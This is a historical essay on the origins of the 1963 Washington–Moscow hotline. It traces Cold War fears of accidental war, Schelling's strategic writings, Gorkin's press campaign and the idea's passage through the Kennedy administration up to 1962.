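# The 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline: an idea prepared before the Cuban Missile Crisis and adopted after it

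## What was the 1963 hotline, and what danger was it meant to reduce?

The Washington–Moscow hotline, officially the Direct Communications Link, is a direct written link between the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union (Russia since 1991). The two governments signed the agreement to build it in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the October 1962 confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The link went into operation on 30 August. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, counts it as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, although it limited no weapons.

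### A written link, not a telephone

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), a very short agreement signed by representatives of the two governments, commits them to set up a direct link "for use in time of emergency" as soon as technically feasible. Each government is responsible for the arrangements on its own territory and promises to keep the link working continuously and to ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of anything the other leader sends over it. An annex covers circuits, machines and costs. The promise of prompt delivery matters because a fast cable achieves little if the message then waits on a duty officer's desk or in a foreign ministry.

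The memorandum does not define an emergency, and on the American side, at least, this was deliberate. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reproduces a State Department account of the negotiations, which describes a US working paper of December 1962. In that paper, the Americans argued that there was no need to list the occasions for using the link in advance, and that it would be better not to. Their one example was a military crisis that directly threatened one of the two states and moved too fast for normal consultation.

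*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) explains that the link began as a pair of teletype connections, in which a machine prints out text that an operator types at the far end, and that it has never been a telephone line. Andrews (2016), in *Was there really a “red telephone” hotline during the Cold War?*, places the American terminal in the Pentagon, not the White House, and says that text was chosen because a telephone call left room for misunderstanding. Popular culture nevertheless depicts the hotline as a red telephone on the president's desk. The myth appears even at the Jimmy Carter Library in Atlanta, where Marsden (2015), in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, describes a red telephone without a dial and a sign saying that a president could pick it up and speak to the Soviet leaders.

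### Why people feared a war that nobody wanted

By the late 1950s each superpower could imagine the other destroying its nuclear forces on the ground, so the United States kept part of its force ready to leave at once. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, parked loaded aircraft at the ends of runways with crews close by, able to take off within 15 minutes. *Alert Operations and the Strategic Air Command* (Strategic Air Command, 1991) reports that SAC had 11 percent of its 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers on alert in 1957, and that the share rose to 20 percent in 1959, a third in 1960 and half in July 1961. By 1961 its B-52 bombers had also flown more than 6,000 sorties to test a second kind of alert, in which some bombers stayed in the air around the clock.

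Missiles then shortened the time leaders had to decide. SAC put its first nuclear-armed intercontinental missile on alert in October 1959, and Soviet missiles of the same class would have needed about half an hour to reach the United States. Leaders would have had only part of that time to make a decision. The Air Force planned three large radar stations, in Greenland, Alaska and Britain, to watch for incoming missiles, and according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, they were meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning before impact. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates that even with the better warning systems of later decades, leaders would have half an hour to decide in the optimistic case, and effectively no time if the missile came from a nearby submarine. A president might start a war by mistake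 after trusting a false warning, or lose the means to retaliate by waiting out a true one.

The warnings could also be false. On 5 October 1960, the new radar at Thule in Greenland sent NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, a warning of a massive Soviet attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar had picked up echoes from the moon. Staff quickly realised the warning was wrong, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

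The next known scare came on 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Goldstein and Miller's 1962 article *Accidental War* draws on a newspaper report in which SAC admitted that for four minutes it had seemed the country might be under nuclear attack. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation traces the scare to a motor that overheated at a relay station in Colorado. SAC headquarters had several telephone and telegraph routes to NORAD, supposedly as backups for one another, but all of them ran through that station, and the failure cut every line. B-52 crews started their engines, with orders not to take off. A bomber already in the air near Thule then radioed the radar station and reported that nothing had happened.

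Neither alarm seems to have come close to starting a war. In both cases the Americans worked out what had happened without asking Moscow. The worry was that the same fault could occur when tensions were higher. The Soviets might also misread the American response, since an observer who learned that American bombers had started their engines would have had no quick way to find out why.

### Accidental war, inadvertent war and surprise attack

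Three terms for these dangers recur in the history of the hotline. *Accidental war* begins with a technical fault, a false alarm or an unauthorized act. If American commanders had mistaken the moon echoes for an attack and launched their missiles, they would have started an accidental war.

An *inadvertent war* is one that neither government wanted, but that the two reach through misreading, miscalculation or escalation. Their actions are deliberate, but they fail to foresee the consequences. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study of escalation by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, uses the Korean War as one of its main examples. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces pushed into North Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention. Beijing had tried to signal that it would fight, but it did so too subtly and did not realize that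 Washington had missed the message. China intervened, and the war continued for two more years.

A *surprise attack* is deliberate. Both superpowers had suffered one in 1941, the Soviet Union from Germany in June and the United States from Japan at Pearl Harbor in December. This is partly why the other two dangers seemed so serious. Officers who expect a surprise attack will read an ambiguous radar signal as the start of one, and each side's readiness to strike first increases the other's. The economist Thomas Schelling called this process the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

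Writers have never used "accidental" and "inadvertent" war consistently. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, a list of what might go wrong if many countries acquired the bomb, the nuclear strategist Kahn (1962) puts lax discipline and unauthorized behaviour under "inadvertent war". Barrett and colleagues also use "inadvertent" when a country fires because of a false alarm. Reiter, in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, uses "accidental" for everything from a deranged officer to a misjudged crisis.

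How common such wars are is also disputed. An article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorization. That seems right, but a leader can authorize a war because of a mistake, as the Korean case suggests, and past wars allowed far more time to correct a mistake than a missile attack would.

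A direct link offers very little protection against a deliberate surprise attack, since the attacker does not want to clear anything up and could use the link to deceive. It was more promising against the other two dangers, where both governments would rather not fight and each lacks information that the other could supply. The US government presented the agreement in these terms, with Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, describing it as a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. Ten days earlier, in a speech at American University that Miller quotes, he had spoken of avoiding "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions" in a crisis.

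The hotline is less suited to the fifteen-minute alarm. Someone has to write a message, send it, translate it and carry it to the other leader, who then has to answer, and all of that is hard to do between a radar warning and an impact. It is better suited to a crisis that lasts hours or days, or to an accident that one side needs to explain before the other reacts.

### How the leaders exchanged messages before 1963

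Before the hotline, messages between the two leaders normally went through their embassies. A letter from the president went to the State Department, which encoded it and cabled it to the American embassy in Moscow. The embassy decoded it and delivered it to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, which passed it up to the leadership. The letter was translated somewhere along the way. Soviet letters could travel through the American embassy in Moscow or the Soviet embassy in Washington. Leaders also sent word through private intermediaries, and when they were in a great hurry they could make a public announcement. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did this at the end of the Cuban crisis, when he announced on Radio Moscow that he would withdraw the missiles, according to DW.

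Diplomats had designed their procedures for care and formality, and in ordinary times a delay of a few hours did no harm. During the Cuban crisis, a message could take half a day to arrive, according to Nextgov's *No Red Phone Ever Connected the White House to Moscow* (2013). A missile would have made the same journey in about half an hour.

### From the first proposals to a working link

The hotline came out of the mostly unsuccessful disarmament diplomacy of the early 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed treaties for *general and complete disarmament*, under which states would give up their armed forces in stages, but they never concluded one. Ideas for lowering the risk of unwanted war first appeared in official texts as minor clauses of these drafts.

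From March 1962 the two sides argued over the drafts in the *Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, a negotiating body in Geneva. It had five members from each Cold War bloc and eight from neither, though France never took up its seat. The American preparation was largely the work of the *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (ACDA), which Congress had created in September 1961 to prepare and negotiate arms control agreements.

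The main dates, from the State Department account and, for April and August 1963, from Miller, are these:

- 1954: The Soviet Union becomes the first country to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack.
- 1958: A conference of experts on surprise attack meets in Geneva and recesses without conclusive results.
- 25 September 1961: Kennedy presents a US disarmament programme to the United Nations. It proposes a commission to study ways of reducing the risk of war, including "failure of communication".
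- 18 April 1962: A US draft treaty outline proposes rapid and reliable communications among heads of government. On 16 July the Soviet Union adds a similar clause to its own draft, but will not separate it from the rest of its programme.
- October 1962: The Cuban Missile Crisis.
- 12 December 1962: The United States proposes communications links between major capitals as a measure that governments could adopt on its own.
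- 5 April 1963: The Soviet Union accepts the idea of a direct link.
- 20 June 1963: The two governments sign the memorandum. The link opens on 30 August.

The idea of a hotline was older than the Cuban Missile Crisis. This complicates the usual short account, in which the crisis frightened two governments into building it. Miller finds that someone raised the idea without success as early as 1958. Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60* mentions a presidential task force that recommended a link in 1961 but won the approval of neither the military nor the State Department. Three months before the crisis, both governments' official treaty drafts already included better communication between leaders, but neither government had acted on it. Within ten months of the crisis, the link was running.

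It is unclear how much it mattered that the idea existed before the crisis. It may have mattered little, because a direct line is a simple idea, and any official who had waited half a day for a letter from Khrushchev might have thought of it unprompted. Or it may have mattered a great deal, because someone had already settled what the link was for, what form it should take and how to answer its opponents, and the leaders might have lost interest before those questions could be worked out from scratch. The dates fit either view. The answer depends on what the earlier proposals contained and whether the drafters of the American paper of December 1962 were working from them.

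## How did studies of accidental war lead to the idea of a direct link?

The first proposals against surprise attack involved observing the other side rather than communicating with it. Moscow made the first of them in 1954. The State Department account on Atomic Archive mentions that Moscow also worried about accidental war, but it does not connect the Soviet proposals with messages between leaders. In the United States, the subject became prominent with President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" plan, under which each country would have let the other photograph its military sites from the air. The reasoning was that a country would not attack if it could not hope for surprise.

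Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book of essays first published in 1960, noted that Eisenhower's plan was unorthodox, since governments normally try to keep an enemy guessing. But a government that is not planning an attack wants its enemy to know that, because an enemy left guessing may strike out of fear. The case for the hotline depends on the same observation.

### Channels for a war already under way

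In March 1957 Schelling published "Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War", an article about how enemies who cannot talk might still keep a war within limits. In informal experiments, he had asked people to choose a place and time to meet someone in New York without communicating beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He thought enemies could coordinate in a similar way if the situation offered a conspicuous place to stop, such as a river or a rule of "no gas". A rule of "some gas", however, raises endless questions about how much and against whom.

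Two governments might not find such a limit in time, so he ended the article with what they could arrange beforehand. The obvious first step was to keep channels open. They should settle who would send and receive messages, on whose authority, with what equipment and through which intermediaries, and who would take over if those people or facilities did not survive. In a nuclear war, each side might have only a moment to decide whether the war was limited or total, and "twelve hours' confusion over how to make contact" could spoil the chance of keeping it limited.

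This nearly describes the hotline, six years before it was adopted. But Schelling was thinking of a war that had already begun, and his minimum requirement was that one side be able to hear the other's offer to surrender. He did not say that the channel should connect the two leaders or that it needed a dedicated line.

Schelling also saw why an adversary might refuse to prepare. American willingness to answer a local attack with nuclear weapons depended partly on the hope that the war would stay limited. By refusing to discuss limits, the Soviet Union could make a limited war seem less likely and the Americans more cautious. Schelling compared this to two people in an aeroplane with parachutes. If they have agreed where to meet on the ground, one may be careless with the plane, so the other prefers not to discuss a meeting place.

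His solution was for one side to speak anyway. If one passenger remarks that he would head for the highest hill, the other will remember it when they have to jump, even if he thought the idea was stupid. This works for limits in war, which a government can announce without a reply, but not for a hotline, because one government cannot install a working terminal in the other's capital by itself.

### The failed conference of 1958

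Western governments initiated the Geneva conference on surprise attack. RAND's Albert Wohlstetter was an adviser to the American delegation. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* became a standard argument that American nuclear forces might not survive a first strike. According to the State Department account, the conference stimulated technical research, but the historian Jeremi Suri, quoted by Miller, called it an exercise in "futility and frustration".

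Some of the difficulty was technical. In "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", a 1959 essay that he reprinted in shorter form in his book, Schelling explained why inspection had become much harder since Eisenhower's proposal. With hydrogen bombs an attacker needed fewer aircraft, missiles cut the time between preparation and impact, and submarines were mobile. Aerial photographs of massing forces were obsolete. An inspection system would need a vast organization that could send reliable reports within hours, and eventually within minutes, without raising too many false alarms. Schelling saw no assurance that anyone could build such a system.

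Inspection could also make an attack more tempting. High winds once put a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force out of action, while those bombers were the country's main means of retaliation. An enemy with inspectors on the airfields would have known it had a few days to strike with little risk.

A government that received a warning still had to decide how to respond. It could attack at once, which meant starting a war if the warning was false. Or it could put more bombers in the air and keep crews on duty around the clock, hoping that its visible readiness would deter the attacker. But the planes would have to land after a few days, and the attacker could wait until then. Schelling suggested using those days to negotiate, and working out in advance what to ask for.

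The failure in Geneva exposed the limits of a policy that relied on observation alone, and Schelling's reply to it already involved talking to the enemy during an emergency. But the State Department account records no proposal for a hotline at Geneva, so it would be an oversimplification to say that the failure produced the hotline.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In a RAND paper from the same year, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of attack could reinforce itself even between rational opponents. The version in his book begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

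Schelling built a small model to find out whether this is more than panic. Each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being surprised at −0.5. Each side also has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, perhaps because its leaders are irrational or because somebody launches the force by mistake.

If the chance is 0.2 on each side, a policy of peace is worth 0.64 to each and a policy of attack 0.4, so both hold back. At 0.8, peace is worth only 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack. The tipping point is 0.5. One unreliable side can be enough to make both attack. If the chance is 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other, the steadier government attacks in self-defence, and its opponent, expecting this, attacks too.

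In this model, the players' worries add nothing to the original risk of a mistake below the tipping point, and above it war is certain. Schelling had expected that mutual suspicion might instead multiply the danger, with each round of "he thinks that I think" adding a little. If real crises resemble the model, modest reassurance could matter a great deal to governments near the tipping point and hardly at all to those far from it.

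That is an inference from the model, and Schelling himself proposed other remedies. He wanted both sides to have less to gain from a surprise attack. He also suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's alert system, since an enemy with a poor system would be more nervous and more likely to act on a false alarm.

### When a message helps

In "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", Schelling asked how the United States could prove to the Soviet Union that it was not attacking. Telling the truth would not usually be enough, he wrote, because an attacker would also deny that it was attacking. A government would have to authenticate certain facts, above all where its forces were and what they could do from there.

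A simple example with made-up numbers shows why. Unlike Schelling's model, it follows the decision of only one side. Suppose that a government loses 40 if it strikes first, whatever the enemy intended. If it waits, it loses 100 if the enemy attacks and 0 if the enemy does not. If the chance of an attack is *p*, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so a government that wants to keep its expected losses down strikes only if *p* is above 0.4. If an ambiguous warning raises *p* to 0.45, the expected loss from waiting rises to 45, so the government strikes.

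Before it does so, a message comes from the other capital to say that no attack is under way.

| Situation | Chance of attack | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of striking first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous warning, no link | 0.45 | 45 | 40 | Strike |
| Message that an attacker would be just as likely to send | 0.45 | 45 | 40 | Strike |
| Message that an attacker would be a fifth as likely to send | about 0.14 | about 14 | 40 | Wait |

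The figure of 0.14 can be worked out from 1,000 warnings of this kind, of which 450 would be real attacks and 550 false alarms. If the enemy sends the message in all 550 false alarms and in a fifth of the attacks, the message arrives 640 times. Attackers send 90 of those messages, and 90 divided by 640 is about 0.14. If all 450 attackers send it too, the message arrives every time and the probability of attack stays at 0.45.

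The same message would not stop a government from striking after a very strong warning. If the radar evidence had already put the chance of attack at 0.9, the message would lower it only to about 0.64. Also, if every innocent government sends a message, a government that hears nothing will conclude that it is under attack, even though the cause may be a broken cable.

Secure forces would help more reliably than a direct link. If most of the government's missiles would survive an attack, reducing the loss from being struck after waiting from 100 to 50, it would strike only if it put the chance of attack above 0.8. It could then wait through the ambiguous warning without any message. On these numbers, Schelling was right to stress this remedy most, with a link as a supplement.

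An attacker would be less likely to send a message if it included details that the recipient could check. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had described how meteors on a radar screen could lead Soviet bombers to set off for the United States. American bombers would set off as well, and when the two fleets noticed each other over the Arctic, each would take the other for a real attack. Schelling thought the governments would have hours at best to agree on how to turn both fleets round, and each would need to see the other comply. Bombers could show that they were complying by deliberately flying within view of the other side's radar. A message that said which aircraft would turn, where and when, would give the radar operators something to look for, and an attacker who sent it would have to turn back or be caught lying.

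This changes the purpose of inspection. Here a government wants the other side to see what it is doing, so it can cooperate with the inspectors. A system much cruder than one built to catch hidden violations might therefore be good enough.

Sometimes words alone might be enough. Schelling gave the example of an accidental nuclear explosion at a Soviet base. Both countries could benefit if Moscow quickly said that it knew the explosion was an accident and did not take it for the start of an American attack.

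One objection is that a determined attacker would study which messages reassure people and send those. The CIA later had similar doubts about a direct link. In the example, the attacker would be trying to raise the proportion from a fifth back to one, and its success would depend on what the recipient could verify in the time available.

### *Red Alert* and the brink of war

Schelling (1960) complained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that novelists had described the start of an accidental war more explicitly than analysts had. Much of the article, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1960, reviews fiction. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, for example, the Albanians bomb Naples, other countries join in, and by the time the war is out of control, nobody has the organization to stop it.

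Schelling preferred *Red Alert*, a paperback thriller by Peter Bryant that later became the basis for the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the novel, an American bomber general believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable and that his country will lose its advantage unless it strikes first, so he tries to force it into the war. Schelling thought the book was more carefully worked out than any non-fiction on how a war might start. He most wanted readers to think about the climax, in which the American and Soviet governments bargain at the last minute. He found the details of this bargaining less plausible than the rest of the book, but hardly anyone else had asked what happens between an accident and a war, or what, apart from luck, decides whether one leads to the other.

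His own answer was that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident matters because it may lead someone to decide that waiting is too dangerous. Preventing accidents is therefore a different task from preventing accidental wars. Keeping loaded bombers in the air, for example, might well lead to more crashes, but it might also reduce the risk of war, because a government with bombers safely in the air has less reason to react at once to an uncertain warning.

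The article then discusses how the two governments could cooperate after an accident. One could tell the other what had happened, make clear that it knew the event was an accident, and ask the other to take no action until the situation was clearer. Without such a message, the other government would have to guess what had happened and how the first government understood it.

Getting back to normal would be harder. If both countries had gone on extraordinary alert, neither would want to relax first, because the other would then be in a good position to attack. But staying on alert would be dangerous too, since accidents and false alarms would become more likely and people would take them more seriously. Schelling called the solution a synchronized relaxation. The two sides would need "facilities for quick negotiation" and would need to have thought beforehand about what timetable each could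 accept.

Standing down from an alert could take hours or days, so a written link would be fast enough. Standing down also required an exchange of offers and replies, whereas a government could explain an accident in a single announcement.

### Preventing, limiting and ending a war

Miller separates three uses for a link. Officials who had lived through the Cuban crisis mainly wanted to prevent a war that neither side intended. Strategists had also thought about how to limit a war once it had begun, the subject of Schelling's 1957 article, and how to end one.

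In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in the journal *Daedalus* in autumn 1960, Schelling (2005) thought almost nobody had faced the possibility that even unconditional surrender might be physically impossible in a nuclear war. If the Soviet leaders sent an urgent message during the war to say that they gave up, it might be a trick to gain an hour, which could matter a great deal. If the message was sincere, ignoring it would be just as terrible. The Soviets would have to prove that they had destroyed or handed over their important weapons, and someone would have to be able to check. A losing government might also need to keep some weapons, because nothing else would oblige the winner to honour its promises.

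In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling added that each side would need something left to bargain with. Intact cities and unfired weapons would be worth more than revenge, especially if the war had begun by mistake. Commanders would therefore have to be able to send their forces more than just an order to attack.

The main objection was that starting a war may look less risky to an enemy that knows it can stop the war if it goes badly. Schelling considered this argument valid but not conclusive. He replied that a government that seems likely to respond with care also gives a frightened enemy less reason to strike first.

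These purposes have different requirements. A link for preventing war has to work in peacetime and during a crisis. If it is also to limit or end a war, its terminals, cables and the people at both ends have to survive nuclear attacks. Schelling had asked in 1957 who would take over if the first people and facilities did not survive, but the later hotline was much better suited to preventing war. Miller cites the strategic analyst Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the hotline's designers had not built it to function in a war.

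### How close the strategists came to proposing a hotline

Schelling's *Daedalus* essay comes closer to the idea of a direct link than his other writings from these years. He proposed that the two countries arrange in advance how they would communicate after an accident, an alarm or a misunderstanding. He wrote that they should agree on "who gets in touch with whom" when they suddenly needed to talk, and that each should think beforehand about how it would reassure the other and what it would ask for in return.

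Yet in discussing the physical arrangements, he wrote more about inspectors and observers than about communication lines. He wanted inspectors within a few hours' travel of wherever a crisis might occur. He thought it might be useful to station Soviet observers around the United States, where they could see for themselves that nothing was happening and report home at once through channels that Moscow trusted. In his book he similarly suggested that, under a possible ban on nuclear tests, the two sides should give inspectors more mobility and better communications than the ban required, so that they could also help in a military crisis.

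This fits his worry about credibility, since Moscow would have more reason to believe its own officer at an American airfield than a message from the president. The 1963 hotline included no such observers, so it solved the problem of slow communication but still left the recipient to decide whether to believe a message.

Miller calls Schelling the father of the hotline idea but does not say who raised it in 1958. The articles of 1957 and 1960 support only part of the claim about Schelling. They explain the purpose of crisis communication and much of what governments would have to settle in advance, but none describes a dedicated line between the two leaders. *Red Alert* comes closer, since its president can speak directly to his Soviet counterpart. In his review, Schelling discusses the bargaining but not the call.

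In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), drew together discussions held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it came, and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. A communications link clearly fit this definition, though it hardly counted for the many people who still took arms control to mean disarmament, because it removed no weapons. Such cooperation did not depend on trust. In the *Daedalus* essay Schelling had pointed out that ancient despots who hated one another deliberately exchanged spies so that each would have a source he could believe.

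The idea still existed only in articles, books and a paperback thriller. Early in 1961, while chairing a committee on the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or surprise, Schelling was amazed to learn that no direct, secure line connected the White House and the Kremlin.

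## Who carried the idea into government, and how far had it got by October 1962?

Schelling's committee worked for John McCloy, a lawyer and former banker whom Kennedy had appointed to advise him on disarmament. Between January and June 1961, the committee's proposal for a direct line went to McCloy, then to the secretary of state, and then to the president. By then a magazine editor had proposed the idea to the public, and apparently to Kennedy and Khrushchev as well.

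### Jess Gorkin's campaign

Jess Gorkin edited *Parade*, a magazine that American newspapers distributed with their Sunday editions. In 1960 he published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev asking for a direct line between them. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* quotes the letter's closing question: "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" Gorkin's version fitted in one sentence and required no knowledge of game theory, whereas Schelling was making his case to readers of RAND papers and scholarly journals.

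He also lobbied in person. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that he raised the idea with Khrushchev and Kennedy in 1960 and that both expressed interest. *High-Stakes Hotline* (Clavin, 2025) adds Richard Nixon, Kennedy's opponent in that year's election, and says that Gorkin spoke to Khrushchev during a visit to the United States. Khrushchev's only visit in 1960 was to the United Nations in New York that autumn, so they probably spoke there, a few weeks before the vote. Clavin was writing a local newspaper column 65 years later, so it is weak evidence for who said what. Still, approaching both candidates was sensible, since one of them was about to become president.

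A candidate could express interest in a telephone link without committing to it. But if Simon and Simon are right, Kennedy and Khrushchev had both heard of the idea from the same American journalist by the time they met in Vienna in June 1961.

Later accounts usually name Gerard Smith as the idea's advocate inside the Eisenhower administration. He directed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which was responsible for long-range planning, until the change of government in January 1961. Smith proposed direct links between Washington and Moscow, but other diplomats and the military objected, and nothing came of it. His successor, George McGhee, began advocating the same idea within months.

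### 1954, 1958 or 1960?

Writers disagree about who first proposed the hotline, and when. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* gives the earliest date, 1954, when it says the Soviet Union publicly suggested the idea, but it cites no source. The State Department account on Atomic Archive says the Soviet Union was the first to propose safeguards against surprise attack that year, but does not mention a Soviet proposal for a line between leaders. Someone has probably confused the two. The claim matters because, if it were true, the hotline would have begun as a Soviet idea that the Americans were slow to accept.

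The first proposal is usually dated to 1958, when, according to Simon and Simon, Schelling and Gorkin suggested a Washington–Moscow link to American officials. Their single note for the passage on the hotline's origins cites a 2013 news-agency story, a book on presidential diplomacy, a 2003 paper on hotlines and two American documents from the Kennedy years, one of which, a memorandum by McGhee, does not mention 1958. Miller also gives 1958 as the year of an unsuccessful attempt. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, place the first proposals in the 1950s, but they cite only Simon and Simon, so their account is not independent evidence.

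There is also reason to doubt the 1958 date in Schelling's case. Early in 1961 he was amazed to find that there was no direct line, which would be odd if he had proposed one to officials in 1958. He may have mentioned the idea in passing and assumed that someone had acted on it. It seems more likely that his proposal was dated to 1958 because his paper on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, the Geneva conference, and *Red Alert*, which includes a telephone call between the leaders, all date from that year.

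The 1960 date rests on Gorkin's open letter to both leaders, which was published under his name. This is the firmest evidence of the three, but it shows only that he was campaigning by then, not that he was the first to think of the idea. Smith may well have proposed his links earlier. In judging how much the preparation mattered, who came first is less important than the fact that by early 1961 a strategist, a journalist and a senior planner had all been pushing for much the same thing.

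### The panel and the CIA

The clearest record of how the idea moved through the government is a memorandum McGhee wrote on 21 June 1961, published in *Volume V, Soviet Union* of the State Department's series of diplomatic documents. McCloy had assembled a panel under Schelling to study war by miscalculation, and it proposed a secure, direct telephone link between the two heads of government. McCloy took the proposal to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who approved it and suggested that Kennedy raise it with Khrushchev at their upcoming summit in Vienna.

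This is probably the 1961 presidential task force that Gale mentions. Gale says it failed to win over the State Department, but McGhee reported that Secretary of State Rusk had said yes. Both accounts can be true if the resistance came from officials below Rusk or arose later. Either way, Rusk recommended the idea to the president, so the State Department did not simply block it in 1961.

In mid-April 1961, about seven weeks before the Vienna summit, the Board of National Estimates, which was responsible for the CIA's broad assessments, also considered a telephone link between the White House and the Kremlin. The CIA memorandum *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) treats the telephone as one of several proposals for preventing a war started by a weapons accident or by one side misreading the other's alert.

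The analysts thought the line would be most obviously useful if a missile or bomber escaped control and headed for the other country. There might be time to warn the other side, which would probably believe the message because hardly anyone would start a nuclear war with a single weapon and then announce it. The threatened government could then put its forces on alert instead of striking first in a panic. Such a warning is a real example of the messages discussed in the last section, which an attacker would be unlikely to send.

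They were less hopeful about ambiguous warnings. If one side felt obliged to raise its alert level, its leader could tell the other that the step was defensive, but he would usually struggle to be believed. Even so, they thought that if both governments truly wanted to avoid war, such a call might stop further provocative moves long enough for ordinary diplomats to get to work.

The memorandum also lists dangers, and it is far from an endorsement. But the analysts expected Khrushchev to favour the idea, especially because it would add to his own prestige and his country's. Kennedy therefore had some reason to think that Khrushchev would not rebuff him if he brought it up.

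### Vienna, June 1961

Kennedy did not raise the direct telephone link with Khrushchev at the summit. McGhee learned this on 7 June, three days after the summit ended, when he asked Charles Bohlen, a veteran Soviet specialist who was briefing the planning staff on the talks. Two weeks later McGhee wrote that, as far as he had heard, the only reason was "the press of other matters".

The summit certainly had a crowded agenda. Kennedy told congressional leaders on 6 June that Laos had been the main subject of the first day. On the second, Khrushchev had rejected the American position on nuclear test ban inspections and then turned to Germany, when his voice began to rise for the first time. He set a December deadline for settling Berlin. Near the end, Kennedy went back to him to stress that access to the city was vital, and Khrushchev answered that if there was to be war, it might as well come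 now.

In these circumstances a telephone link could easily drop off the agenda. But when one leader told the other to let the war come now, there was a very good opening for the subject, and raising it would have taken five minutes. Kennedy seems to have regarded the link as a useful extra that could wait.

After the summit, the State Department instructed its embassies to tell foreign diplomats that the talks had opened the channels between the two governments more fully and should have made a dangerous misjudgment less likely. Future contacts would go through the normal diplomatic channels.

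### The Berlin crisis

McGhee did not want to wait, and he addressed a memorandum to Foy Kohler, the assistant secretary for European affairs, on 21 June. He based it on the widely expected crisis over Berlin. He argued that at the height of the crisis each government would be trying to judge whether the other was about to strike first, and that one that thought a strike probable "may well hit first". This is Schelling's idea of reciprocal fear, applied to Berlin.

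Under his plan, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, would put the proposal directly to Khrushchev. Meanwhile the department would work out how to install a telephone line between its building and the embassy, which the two heads of government could use. If Khrushchev agreed, experts who had served on McCloy's panel would go to Moscow to discuss what else the two sides needed to arrange for the telephone to be useful.

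That last step most closely follows Schelling's advice to prepare for such conversations in advance. The choice of terminals is odder, because a line ending at the American embassy would have left Khrushchev either travelling there in the middle of a crisis or relying on a further connection across Moscow. McGhee may have chosen the embassy because the department could plan that much without asking the Soviets for anything.

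Another of his reasons for moving quickly was that the request itself would show Moscow that Washington saw a grave risk of a Berlin crisis growing into general nuclear war, which "might give the Kremlin food for thought". He therefore wanted the proposal to frighten the Soviets before a crisis, as well as the telephone to reassure them during one. Both aims made sense, but a Soviet official reading the offer could reasonably have wondered which was the main one.

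McGhee also wrote that Khrushchev's past statements suggested he would approve. He did not identify the statements, but he may have had the conversation with Gorkin in mind. Simon and Simon say that the Berlin crisis drew the State Department's attention back to the link in July 1961, though McGhee's memorandum is slightly earlier, and that Khrushchev then privately reaffirmed his interest. They do not say when or to whom. Khrushchev's private interest is plausible, since several Americans independently believed in it, but we can infer little from these accounts about what he would have agreed to.

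East Germany sealed the border in Berlin in August 1961, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other across it in October. The president still had no direct way to reach Khrushchev when the relay station in Colorado failed in November.

### From a telephone to a treaty clause

The idea entered disarmament diplomacy in September 1961 and changed form there. According to the State Department account, the programme that Kennedy presented to the United Nations that month contained measures to prevent unwanted war. Governments would give notice of large military movements and manoeuvres, and observers would watch transport centres and air bases. The programme included communication only as a subject for a proposed commission to study.

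The American treaty outline of April 1962 went further, adding an exchange of military missions and a clause on communications that covered the secretary-general of the United Nations as well as heads of government. The Soviet draft treaty, presented in March, had contained nothing on war by accident or miscalculation. On 16 July the Soviet delegation added a matching clause, along with military missions, notice of major movements and a ban on joint manoeuvres by the forces of two or more states. Simon and Simon date the Soviet text to June, but the State Department account is safer to rely on because it gives the exact day.

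This was progress on paper. In the summer of 1961 the link had been a suggestion in American memoranda. A year later both governments had included something like it in official proposals, and American negotiators could cite the Soviet text to their Soviet counterparts.

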